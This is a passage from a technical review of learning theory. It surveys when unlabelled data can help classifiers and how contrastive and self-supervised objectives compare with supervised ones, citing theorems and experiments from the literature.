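The framework also challenges van den Oord and colleagues' account of InfoNCE as a way to maximise mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one representation from another. Any reversible scrambling of a representation leaves its mutual information unchanged, so this quantity alone cannot explain why the learned representations are useful. Mikulasch and Zenke trained matching pairs of methods with and without an extra mutual-information term and found no systematic difference in accuracy. The way of estimating entropy did affect accuracy, with two methods that differed only in this respect reaching 65.3% and 69.5% on a set of small images in 100 categories.

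If the encoder gives different outputs for different inputs, matching distributions in this way is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which means making the observed data as probable as possible under the model. Next-token prediction applies the same principle directly to text. On this view, a contrastive image encoder and a language model are more alike than their losses suggest, and they differ mainly in where the researcher's assumptions enter. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, while the image methods assign them to representations, so the researcher can decide which inputs should end up near each other.

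This affects what we should expect such an encoder to know. van den Oord and colleagues describe the aim as keeping what different parts of a signal share and discarding local detail and noise. Mikulasch and Zenke think little is lost. Researchers estimate that natural images vary along only a few tens of independent dimensions, while the representations often have hundreds or thousands, which leaves ample room for detail. If Mikulasch and Zenke are right, self-supervised training mostly rearranges information so that a simple classifier can easily use the general features, and the representation still contains details such as the sofa the cat is sleeping on.

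## Theorems on when unlabelled data can help

A large collection of unlabelled photographs gives a learner information about p(x), the distribution of inputs. Predicting a label y from an input x depends on p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. p(x) alone does not determine p(y|x), because the same photographs could be labelled with the species, the weather or the photographer's name without changing p(x).

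Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey the theory and describe Seeger's (2000) mathematical form of this point. Suppose that one parameter determines p(x), another determines p(y|x), and the two are independent. Then unlabelled inputs do not change what a learner using Bayes' rule infers about p(y|x).

Unlabelled data can help a little even when p(x) is unrelated to p(y|x), because a classifier's error rate depends on both. Mistakes on common inputs raise it more than mistakes on rare ones, and unlabelled data show which inputs are common. In 2005 Kääriäinen used this to choose among classifiers that all fit the labelled examples perfectly. The method measures how often each pair disagrees on unlabelled data, then picks the classifier whose largest disagreement with any other is smallest. If one of the candidates is exactly right, this improves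 the guaranteed error by at most a factor of two. Larger gains generally need an assumption that connects p(x) to p(y|x).

### The cluster assumption

The cluster assumption is that two inputs should have the same label if they can be joined by a path that stays in regions where inputs are common. It is a more general form of the low-density separation behind pseudo-labelling. If a thousand points form two tight groups, and all the points in each group share a label, one labelled point from each group determines the labels of the other 998. With only those two labelled points, a supervised learner could place the boundary anywhere between them.

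Rigollet (2018), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, makes the idea precise enough to prove a rate. Take the region where the density p(x) is at least some level λ, and divide it into its separate connected pieces. The assumption is that the best possible classifier gives a single answer throughout each piece. A learner that knows the pieces can take a majority vote among the labelled examples in each one. With n labelled examples, its expected error inside the pieces exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

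$$2\sum_j \delta_j\, e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}$$

Here δ_j is the share of inputs that fall in piece j, multiplied by how one-sided the labels there are on average, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (complete agreement).

If two groups are equally large and every example in a group has the same label, each δ is 0.5, and the bound is about 0.4% with 50 labels and less than 0.001% with 100. Without such an assumption, the excess error of supervised learning typically shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so doubling the labels cuts it by only about 30%. The bound is considerably weaker when the labels within a group are mixed. If only three quarters of each group had the majority label, each δ would be 0.25, and the bound with 100 labels would be about 4%.

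The guarantee covers only the dense regions, and Rigollet shows that unlabelled data do not improve the rate outside them. Lowering λ extends the guarantee to more inputs, but it also makes the assumption stronger, because the dense regions grow and may merge.

The assumption misleads a learner when points in the same group have different labels. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each point has two features and the points form a left group and a right group. The label depends on which of two sloping lines a point lies near, and both lines run through both groups. The points (−4, −2) and (4, 2) are in different groups but share a label because they lie on the same line. Standard semi-supervised methods put the boundary in the gap between the groups and get almost half the points wrong,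 which is no better than guessing. More unlabelled points would locate this boundary more exactly but would not correct it.

Unlabelled data alone cannot confirm the assumption that labels follow the groups in the data. Labelled examples can, but Mey and Loog conjecture that checking the assumption probably takes as many labels as learning the task directly. In 2013, Azizyan and colleagues found a partial solution for tasks that predict a quantity. Their method has a setting for how heavily it relies on dense regions, and at zero it is purely supervised. Choosing the setting by its accuracy on held-out labelled examples adds an error of order ln(n)/n, so the method loses little accuracy if the assumption is false.

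### How few labels can be enough

Castelli and Cover studied a very favourable case in 1995. In their model, nature first picks a category, with probability q for one and 1 − q for the other, and then draws an input from that category's density, f₁ or f₂. They assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs, and that only one combination of densities could have produced the mixture. The learner can therefore work out both densities without labels, and needs labels only to decide which density belongs to which category. Its error above the minimum is then at most roughly

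$$\left(2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\int\sqrt{f_1(x)\,f_2(x)}\,dx\right)^n$$

The integral measures how much the densities overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical densities. If the categories are equally common and the integral is 0.5, each additional label halves the bound.

Singh, Nowak and Zhu asked in 2008 when unlabelled data make a difference in less favourable cases. In their model, the inputs come from several clusters, which may be separate or overlapping, and the label probabilities change smoothly within each cluster. The result depends on the margin, the width of the gap or overlap between clusters. If the margin is wide, a supervised learner can find the clusters from its labelled examples alone, and if it is very narrow, a learner cannot find them even with the unlabelled examples. Semi-supervised learning has an advantage when the margin lies roughly between $m^{-1/d}$ and $n^{-1/d}$,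 for n labelled and m unlabelled examples with d features. In this range, a supervised learner's error can fall no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, while a semi-supervised learner can achieve $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where α measures how smoothly the label probabilities change. With two features and α = 2, these rates are $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-2/3}$.

This window shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. With two features, a learner that has a hundred times as many unlabelled as labelled examples can detect gaps that are narrower by a factor of ten. That factor falls to 1.6 with ten features and to about 1.05 with a hundred.

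A learner can also need a very large amount of unlabelled data. Mey and Loog note that the error in locating clusters shrinks only polynomially with the number of unlabelled examples. So for a learner's error to fall exponentially with the number of labels, the number of unlabelled examples must grow exponentially too.

These results show what some learner could achieve, but the learners in them do not resemble the ones people usually train. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, prove a guarantee for self-training by gradient descent. Their inputs have d features and form two round clouds of equal size, centred on opposite sides of the origin. At each step, a linear classifier assigns pseudo-labels to a fresh batch of unlabelled examples, trains on them, and rescales its weights to length 1. Without the rescaling,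 it could lower its loss just by making its weights larger, which changes none of its predictions. If the first classifier's error is below a fixed threshold, about d/ε² unlabelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, bring the error to within ε of the best possible, so halving ε takes about four times as many. When the clouds are far enough apart, a number of labelled examples proportional to d is enough to train that first classifier, however small ε is.

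The guarantee is compatible with the earlier example in which a pseudo-label strengthened a network's wrong answer about a fox. It applies only when the first classifier is already mostly right and the clouds are shaped so that the best boundary lies midway between them.

Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell proposed in 1998, instead assumes that each input can be split into two views, either of which is enough to work out the label. For a web page, one view might be the text on the page and the other the wording of links that point to it. A correct classifier for the text and a correct classifier for the links must then agree on every page, so the learner can use unlabelled pages to rule out pairs of classifiers that disagree.

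Agreement is only informative if the views are not copies of each other, since two classifiers that read the same words could easily make the same mistakes. Co-training is therefore suited to views that are independent once the label is known:

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = p(x_1 \mid y)\, p(x_2 \mid y)$$

Among pages about university courses, for instance, the wording of the links would not help predict the wording of the page. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this condition restrictive for realistic situations. The requirement that each view is sufficient on its own can be relaxed. Sridharan and Kakade proved in 2008 that if each view adds at most ε information about the label once the other is known, the error increases by at most √ε.

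### Limits when nothing links inputs to labels

Ben-David, Lu and Pál conjectured in 2008 that, without such assumptions, even complete knowledge of p(x) reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor. The constant may depend on the class of functions the learner chooses from. They proved the conjecture for simple classes, such as single thresholds on a line.

Later results depend on the size of the class, commonly measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for thresholds that label everything to their right "yes", because none can label one point "yes" and another further right "no". Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi proved in 2013 that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture holds for classes of finite VC dimension when the labels contain no errors. It fails for some classes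 of infinite VC dimension.

A constant factor may still be large. Mey and Loog describe two categories that lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. A learner that has found the spheres from unlabelled data needs only one label per sphere, while the number of labels a supervised learner needs grows with d.

Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, found that unlabelled data helps for one class of functions but not for another. In the first class, each input is a string of b bits, and the unknown function returns the bit at one position. Suppose one position contains a 1 half of the time and every other position only 1% of the time. A learner that knows p(x) knows which position is balanced. The other positions are nearly interchangeable because they almost always contain 0, so the learner only has to choose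 between the balanced position and any one of the rest. The number of labels this takes does not depend on b.

A learner that doesn't know p(x) has to search all b positions, and with few labelled examples, many positions match the labels by chance. The number of labels it needs grows with log b, so the advantage of knowing p(x) has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. With the constants in the proof, the two bounds separate only when b has about 25,000 digits, although the true gap may appear sooner.

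Golovnev and colleagues prove that knowing p(x) has essentially no value for learning the class of all functions on a finite set of inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the learner has seen labels for 600. For any labelling of the full set, there is a second labelling that agrees with it on those 600 and gives the opposite answer on the other 400. Even if the learner knows p(x) exactly, it has the same evidence in both cases, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction on the other 400 inputs is wrong under one of the two labellings, so the learner must get at least 200 wrong under at least one of them.

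Some of the most favourable theorems for semi-supervised learning assume that the learner knows p(x) exactly. In an example from Niyogi, the inputs lie on a closed curve of unknown shape, with one label on each half. A learner that knows the curve only has to find the two points where the label changes. A supervised learner cannot guarantee success with any fixed number of labels, because a curve can wind to fit any labelling of any set of points.

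Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, show that no fixed number of unlabelled examples can make a task learnable if it can't be learned from labelled examples alone. If n labelled and m unlabelled examples were enough for a task, n + m labelled examples would be enough too, because a supervised learner could ignore m of the labels. Niyogi's example is consistent with this because, although a finite number of unlabelled points reveals any one curve, no single number is enough for every curve.

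A finite amount of unlabelled data can still make learning faster. Göpfert and colleagues construct a problem in which the excess error falls as 1/√n with n labelled examples alone, and as 1/n when at least n² unlabelled examples are added. Part of their construction has two possible inputs, and the more common one is more likely to have the label 1, so counting unlabelled examples can show which input that is. They describe their examples as artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally. They also prove that if the error with labels alone falls as a power of n, unlabelled data can improve the rate only if the number of unlabelled examples grows faster than the number of labelled ones.

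### Predicting causes and predicting effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that causation can be used to predict when p(x) and p(y|x) are linked. They assume that how a cause produces its effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. The distribution of the cause and the distribution of the effect given the cause then contain no information about each other. Their example is the cellular machinery that splices genetic sequences, which may work the same way in different species even though the sequences differ.

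If x is the cause and y the effect, p(x) and p(y|x) are independent in this sense, and unlabelled inputs cannot improve an estimate of p(y|x). If y is the cause, the independent pair is p(y) and p(x|y), and the learner's two distributions are

$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x \mid y), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}$$

When the label causes the input, the distribution of inputs and the probability of each label given an input both depend on how common each label is and what inputs it produces, so one may contain information about the other. With handwritten digits, for example, a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. The argument also fits the theorems. Mey and Loog point out that Seeger's model draws the input first and then the label, while Castelli and Cover's draws the label first.

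The causal direction is less obvious for annotated photographs. The animal in front of the camera causes the image, so if y is the animal, the task is to predict a cause. But the annotator chooses a word after looking at the image, so if y is that word, the task is to predict an effect.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their argument on other researchers' published experiments. One collection compared ordinary regression with a semi-supervised version on 31 data sets. Before analysing the results, Schölkopf and colleagues used their own judgement to sort the data sets. They classed seven as anticausal, meaning that the quantity to predict was a cause of some of the inputs or shared a hidden cause with them. They classed nine as causal, meaning that the quantity was an effect of the inputs, and left the rest unclassified. The semi-supervised version had lower error on all seven anticausal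 data sets. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if unlabelled data made no difference, was 0.0156 for the anticausal data sets and 0.6523 for the causal ones.

With only seven data sets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value this two-sided test can give, and it gives that value whenever all seven differences go in the same direction. The higher value for the causal data sets does not show that unlabelled data never help there, since nine data sets may be too few to detect a modest gain. Schölkopf and colleagues also did not directly test whether the two groups differed from each other. Their evidence on classification is even weaker, because only one of eight data sets in one collection and three of 26 in another were causal.

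A later test by von Kügelgen and colleagues adds limited support. They study tasks whose inputs include both causes and effects, such as predicting a disease from risk factors and symptoms, and argue that the useful information comes from how symptoms depend on risk factors. Their method fits one function that predicts symptoms from risk factors in patients with the disease, and another in patients without it. It then repeatedly pseudo-labels the unlabelled patient who best fits either function.

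With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, this method averaged 65.9% accuracy on a diabetes data set and 71.9% on a heart disease data set, while supervised logistic regression averaged 62.6% and 52.6%. But a conventional semi-supervised method that does not distinguish causes from effects reached 74.6% on heart disease, and a different supervised model reached 66.9% on diabetes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues report that their methods did worse when they swapped the causes and effects, but give no figures. Their experiments do not compare purely causal tasks with purely anticausal ones, so they do not test the difference predicted by the original argument. The researchers add that the premise may fail if a hidden factor influences both the cause and the way it produces its effect.

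### What carries over to deep networks

The limits apply equally to deep networks. If a network improves at a task by training on unlabelled photographs, something must connect the photographs to the labels. In FixMatch, the programmer's choice of distortions provides part of this connection, because training treats a photograph of a fox and a heavily recoloured copy as neighbours, however much their pixels differ.

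The positive guarantees are harder to transfer. If the features are the 120,000 numbers in a small colour photograph, a hundred times as many unlabelled examples would shrink the smallest detectable gap in Singh, Nowak and Zhu's theorem by about 0.004%. A network that benefits from unlabelled photographs is therefore probably not finding clusters directly among the pixels.

Natural images seem to vary along only a few tens of dimensions, which may help learners that use unlabelled data. But for tasks that predict a quantity, Lafferty and Wasserman proved in 2007 that supervised learners can exploit this low dimensionality just as well. Unlabelled data gives an additional advantage only if the quantity also changes smoothly along those dimensions.

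Theorists have also studied methods used with deep networks. Frei and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' 2021 analysis of consistency regularisation, which trains a network to give similar answers for different versions of an input. Frei and colleagues' own theorem covers a recognisable form of self-training, but only for a linear classifier on two round clouds of data points. A deep network might turn photographs into representations that form such clouds, but the theorem assumes that shape and doesn't cover how a network would learn to produce it.

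## Theorems comparing self-supervised and supervised objectives

Another group of theorems starts from the losses used to train deep encoders. Theorists compare the loss of a self-supervised method with a supervised loss and work out how far the two can differ. If the difference is tiny, removing the labels may change less than it seems to.

### A supervised loss close to the contrastive one

Contrastive learning treats every other photograph as a negative, or wrong match, even if it shows the same kind of animal. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) analyzes how much these mistaken negatives matter. It uses a slight variant of the InfoNCE loss that leaves the correct match out of the denominator, so the sum covers only versions of the other photographs in the training set. Each term in the sum is e raised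 to a cosine similarity. The supervised loss, NSCL (negatives-only supervised contrastive loss), has the same formula but also leaves other photographs with the same label out of the sum. Labels therefore serve only to remove mistaken negatives, and no term of NSCL directly pulls together different photographs with the same label.

Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the numerators and leaves log(1 + S/D), where S is the sum of the same-label terms and D the sum of the rest. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so every term lies between 1/e and e. If there are N photographs and no class has more than n_max of them, S has at most n_max terms per augmentation and D has at least N − n_max. The worst case gives

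$$0 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSCL}} \;\le\; \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{\max}\, e^2}{N - n_{\max}}\right)$$

With C classes of equal size, the fraction becomes e²/(C − 1). The gap is then at most about 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. The proof assumes nothing about the encoder, the photographs or the augmentations. In practice the negatives come from a batch, which makes the bound looser. With 100 classes and batches of 1,024 photographs, the bound is about 0.55 at best.

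The bound's small values also depend on the temperature, τ. Luthra and colleagues' loss has no temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1. Dividing the similarities by τ puts each term between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$, so e² in the bound becomes $e^{2/\tau}$. With 1,000 classes, the bound is still about 0.05 at τ = 0.5, but it is about 13 at τ = 0.1. A bound of 13 is useless, because even an encoder that gave every photograph the same output would have a loss of only about 9.7 in one of SimCLR's batches of 8,192. The factor $e^{2/\tau}$ also appears in a later bound on how far the two kinds of training can diverge, in *Self-Supervised Learning Supervised Learning* (Galanti and Luthra, 2026).

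At low temperatures, both the bound and the gap itself can be large. Suppose an encoder separates 1,000 classes perfectly, with similarity 1 between photographs of the same class and almost 0 between photographs of different classes. The gap is then about 0.003 at τ = 1 and about 3.1 at τ = 0.1. The mistaken negatives widen the gap most once the encoder has learned to group photographs by class.

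Even with τ at 1, nearly equal losses did not produce equally useful encoders. Luthra and colleagues trained an encoder on each loss, then fitted linear probes with 100 labels per class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the contrastive encoder reached 86.3% and the NSCL encoder 95.6%. The scores were 61.7% and 73.7% on CIFAR-100, and 72.9% and 81.3% on 100 of ImageNet's categories. Using labels only to remove mistaken negatives therefore raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. They acknowledge that two losses can be close in value without having similar minimisers.

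### The bound holds for meaningless labels too

The only property of the classes that affects the bound is their size. If the photographs were divided at random into 100 equal groups, the contrastive loss would also be within 0.07 of the NSCL loss for those groups.

A second theorem by Luthra and colleagues shows that if the encoder can be any function with enough output dimensions, it minimizes the NSCL loss by giving all photographs in a class the same representation and placing the classes equally far apart. Combined with the bound, this means that such an encoder's contrastive loss is within 0.07 of the lowest possible. The contrastive loss is exactly the same whether the classes are 100 species or the 100 groups drawn at random, because it depends only on how the representations are arranged. The closeness of the contrastive and NSCL losses therefore cannot explain why trained encoders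 group photographs of foxes together.

Luthra and colleagues also prove a result about probes that does depend on the labelling. For a task with C′ classes and m labels per class, where m is at least 10, the error of a linear probe is at most

$$(C'-1)\left[14\,\tilde{V} + \frac{28.5}{m}\,V\right]$$

Here V is the average spread within a class, relative to the squared distance between class centres, and Ṽ counts only the spread along the line that joins two centres. The representations of fox photographs can vary widely without causing a probe to misclassify them, as long as they don't vary in the direction of the cats. In the paper's experiments, contrastive training reduced V only modestly but cut Ṽ to about a tenth. But the guarantee is weak. For tasks with two classes and 500 labels per class, a refined version put the error below 45%, when guessing would give 50%. The theorem also takes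 Ṽ as given, so it doesn't explain why training without labels should reduce the spread along the lines between real categories.

### Equal losses, different encoders

An earlier explanation, from Arora and colleagues in 2019, relied on the augmentations. It in effect assumed that all photographs of a class have the same distribution of distorted versions. An encoder that matches versions of one photograph must then also match different photographs of the same class. The assumption is very strong, because a crop of one fox photograph is rarely a possible crop of another.

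The 2021 version by HaoChen and colleagues required only some overlap between the distorted copies of different images. If a close-up of one fox's fur could pass for a close-up of another's, pulling together the representations of each fox's copies also pulls the two foxes' representations together. A chain of such overlaps can connect a whole class. This is much like the cluster assumption, except that distortions, rather than dense regions, link one example to the next.

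Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, tested whether distorted versions of different photographs overlap. For each class in CIFAR-10, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 photographs a new distorted version had come from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, so the versions hardly overlapped. Contrastive learning still worked well with the same distortions.

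They also prove that without overlap, no guarantee based only on the augmentations, the loss and the number of output dimensions can be useful. If every augmented version can be traced to its original photograph, an encoder can identify that photograph and output another photograph's representation instead. Shuffling the representations of all the photographs in this way leaves the contrastive loss as low as before, but mixes the foxes with the cats and dogs. When the representation has far fewer dimensions than there are photographs, some shuffle reduces a linear probe's accuracy to nearly chance.

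Their simplest counterexample uses lists of numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on the first few numbers in a list. The augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by one random factor between 0 and 1. The multiplication doesn't change any signs, so an encoder can still identify the original list, even though the augmentation looks ideal because it changes only what is irrelevant to the label.

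| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect encoder | 4.939 | 100% |
| Useless encoder | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss but almost the best accuracy. It can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it cannot undo the random scaling by reading off the signs. This limit, rather than the loss itself, makes it match two versions of a list by the numbers that stay fixed, which are the ones that determine the label. For linear encoders and a closely related loss, Saunshi and colleagues prove that when the label is simply the first number, the probe's error goes to zero as the loss approaches the lowest value a linear encoder can reach.

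Saunshi and colleagues found the same effect in image networks in 2022. They added a few scattered pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph, which hardly changed its appearance but identified it uniquely. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, did not use the extra pixels and still learned useful features. A vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and compares them, reached a much lower contrastive loss, but its accuracy was close to chance. With SimCLR's usual augmentations and no extra pixels, the architectures performed alike, so ordinary training may seldom cause this problem. Even in that setting, Saunshi and colleagues could produce an encoder with a low loss and poor accuracy by deliberately altering the training procedure and the network.

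Later theory tries to describe what the architecture contributes. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others in the data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recovering the hidden variables that generate the data. If the training pairs do not meet a diversity condition, the contrastive loss cannot determine how those variables are arranged. In experiments, more data did not help unless the encoder's structure restricted the possible solutions.

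Inductive bias has a different role in supervised learning, where it mainly helps a model generalize from its training examples to new ones. With unlimited labelled examples, a classifier with the lowest possible error is accurate by definition, whatever its architecture. The counterexample concerns the average loss over all possible inputs, so unlimited unlabelled data would not remove it.

### The same objective with other labels

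Another derivation connecting the two objectives does depend on what the labels mean. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* starts with a supervised objective that pulls each photograph's representation towards its class's average and pushes it away from the most similar average of another class. Without labels, the class average is unknown, so the paper substitutes the average representation of distorted versions of the same photograph. With further approximations and assumptions, including equal class sizes and distortions that are not too strong, the result closely resembles SimCLR's loss.

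The substitute is better when the two averages are closer. A good set of augmentations might bring the average of one fox photograph's versions close to the average for all foxes. This would not work for random groups of photographs, because each group's average would lie near the middle of the whole collection. In ImageNet experiments that added or removed augmentations, accuracy tended to be higher when the two averages were closer. The paper therefore counts the choice of augmentations as a type of supervision, since it determines which changes the encoder should ignore.

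Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *The Birth of Self Supervised Learning*, claim that the supervised and self-supervised objectives are identical and that only the labels differ. They say supervised training uses the labels of a given task, while self-supervised training uses implicit labels that give the best worst-case performance across downstream tasks.

A simple case shows how this can be true. Suppose a linear final layer predicts labels from a representation, the loss is squared error, and the final layer is always the best one possible. Let Z be a table with one row of numbers per example, scaled so that its columns have length 1 and are uncorrelated, which costs the predictor nothing because the final layer can undo it. Minimising the error is then the same as maximising

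$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\; z_i \cdot z_j$$

where G is 1 for two examples with the same label and 0 otherwise. The names of the classes have disappeared, and only the information about which examples belong together remains. If G is instead 1 for two versions of the same photograph, the formula describes a self-supervised method. It pulls the versions together, and the condition on Z prevents collapse. In effect, every photograph has become a class of its own, so no grouping of photographs gets special treatment.

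If this holds in general, self-supervised encoders are versatile because of their targets, not a special loss, and a supervised encoder with suitable labels could be just as versatile. This agrees with Hernandez-Garcia's view that self-supervised methods are variants of supervised learning. The difference would then be in which examples each method treats as belonging together.

Balestriero and LeCun describe their assumptions as minimal, but Luthra and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as an equivalence in linear models between supervised squared-error losses and certain objectives that resemble VICReg. VICReg trains a model to represent two versions of an input similarly while keeping the numbers in the representation varied and uncorrelated. The equivalence is exact within those limits, whereas the NSCL bound is approximate but covers any encoder. Neither result describes how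 a model changes during training, so neither shows whether methods with a moving target, such as BYOL, change in the same way as supervised ones.

### Choosing a model before seeing the labels

If the two kinds of learning are so close, it might be possible to train a supervised model without its labels and add them at the end. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, do this by writing each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels:

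$$\hat{f}(x^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x^*)\, y_i$$

The nearest-neighbour method, for example, might estimate the price of a house by averaging the prices of the five most similar houses. Each of those five has a weight of one fifth, and all others have a weight of zero. The weights depend on the houses' features, not their prices.

Someone still has to choose the number of neighbours, usually by checking which number best predicts held-out labels. Allerbo and Schön instead require predictions for new inputs to vary about as much as the labels do. Replacing the unknown labels with random numbers turns this into a condition on the weights alone. In one version, the squares of the weights should add up to about 1 on average. For small neural networks, they train on random labels while tracking how much each training label contributes to each prediction. Once the network's parameters are fixed,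 they substitute the real labels.

For ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, they prove that this procedure's error is less than 2.45 times the lowest error any penalty could achieve. The guarantee applies to very large data sets in which the signal is between 1 and 80 times as strong as the noise. Outside that range, the ratio of the two errors can grow without limit.

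With 500 training examples, a network with one hidden layer classified 75% of handwritten digits correctly when its parameters were chosen without labels, and 82% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 33% and 32%. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did much worse without labels, falling from 83% to 29% on the digits. A decision tree uses labels to choose which feature to split on, and random labels don't help with that choice.

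The experiment shows that labels are hardly needed to set the parameters of some small models. Every prediction still uses all 500 labels, so the experiment does not show that a model can do without them. A network that classifies a third of CIFAR-10 images correctly has probably not learned much about objects under either procedure. Allerbo and Schön kept the training sets small because tracking the weights is computationally demanding, and they do not recommend the method for practical use.

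They also suggest a stronger hypothesis, that the best prediction may always be a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on those labels. The class of functions that return one bit of a string is a counterexample. Suppose each string has 1,000 random bits, each +1 or −1, and a learner sees 20 labelled strings. A learner that compares each position with the labels will almost certainly find the right one, because the chance that at least one wrong position matches all 20 labels is about one in a thousand. If the weights don't depend on the labels, the learner can only combine 20 fixed functions, one per example, and these combinations cannot closely approximate most of the 1,000 uncorrelated functions in the class. Averaged over the class, its squared error is at least 98% of what it would get by always predicting zero. Labels can therefore show a model which features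 matter, as well as name groups it has already found.

### When more data does not help

A self-supervised method has to get this information from somewhere else. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it gets the wrong information. In the paper's model, the data vary in several directions, k of which carry the signal, while the rest contain only noise unrelated to the labels. The model's linear encoder has k outputs, so it does best if it keeps all the signal directions and drops the noise.

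With enough labelled examples, the supervised model ignores the noise whatever the augmentations are. If thousands of photographs labelled "cat" include some taken in fog and others in sunshine, the model can learn that fog does not predict the label. But two distorted versions of one photograph usually contain the same fog, so a method that matches them can use the fog as a clue, and adding more photographs does not make the clue less useful.

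For methods that match two representations, the theorem reduces to a comparison between directions. Let v be how much the data vary in a direction, and a how much variation the augmentation adds there. The encoder keeps the k directions with the highest values of

$$\frac{v}{v+a}$$

Methods that reconstruct the original input, as masked autoencoders do, instead keep the directions with the highest values of $v/\sqrt{v+a}$, which favours directions with a lot of variation. An example with made-up numbers shows the difference:

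| Direction | v | a | Score when matching representations | Score when reconstructing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Weak noise | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Strong noise | 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 1.83 |

An encoder that can keep only one direction keeps the weak noise under matching, because the augmentation hardly disturbs it, and the strong noise under reconstruction, because it makes up most of the input. More data would make the estimates of v more accurate but would not change the order. To make matching drop the weak noise, an engineer can add noise of the same kind to the augmentation, with at least three quarters of the weak noise's variance in the data.

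Van Assel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised methods, unlike supervised ones, need augmentations aligned with the irrelevant features. Their formula supports this with a qualification, because it only requires the augmentation to disturb every noise direction relatively more than any signal direction. A generic augmentation may already do so, in which case the required amount of matched noise is zero.

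The theorem also assumes that the representation has no spare dimensions. Real representations usually have some, so they may encode both fog and foxes. A probe could then learn to ignore the fog, though it would need labels to do so.

This result is compatible with the claim that the two objectives are identical up to their labelling. In supervised training, a clear photograph of a cat and a foggy one have the same label, which is evidence that fog is irrelevant. When each photograph is its own class, the members of a class are augmented copies of one photograph, so they all have the same fog unless the augmentation changes it. The loss can therefore be the same while the targets provide different evidence, and no number of unlabelled photographs makes up for that difference.

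Van Assel and colleagues tested the prediction on deep networks by corrupting the photographs in CIFAR-10. Each photograph kept the same corruption throughout training, and the test photographs had corruption of the same type and strength. SimCLR and a supervised network used the same architecture and augmentations. As fog or frost grew stronger, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%.

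They then added a milder version of the same corruption to the augmentations. With fog at the fourth of five strengths, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 67.1%. At the fifth strength, VICReg's rose from 43.5% to 70.9%. The benefit was less consistent across all the corruptions, appearing in 67.5% of 80 settings for SimCLR and, in a smaller set of tests, 85% for VICReg and 60% for BYOL. They tried two milder versions in each setting, and if a gain from either counted as an improvement, chance alone would produce improvements in about two thirds of settings. The large gains with fog are therefore better evidence than the overall counts. The theory also does not cover corruptions that destroy part of the signal, such as heavy spatter over the object.

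Experiments also supported the comparison between matching and reconstruction. On corrupted photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, fell by an average of 25% in relative terms from the mildest corruption to the most severe. The average relative drop was about 11% for DINO and 12% for BYOL, which learn by matching.

*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) derives augmentations that lead to a chosen representation. It finds that these augmentations don't need to be similar to the data or diverse, and that the best ones depend strongly on the architecture. But the derivation starts from the chosen representation, so the designer must already know which features to keep.

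## Memorising labels and the gap between training and test

A network can classify its training photographs correctly by learning what foxes look like, or by memorising which photographs have the label "fox". If supervised networks memorise a lot, training an encoder without labels might improve generalisation simply because the encoder has no labels to memorise.

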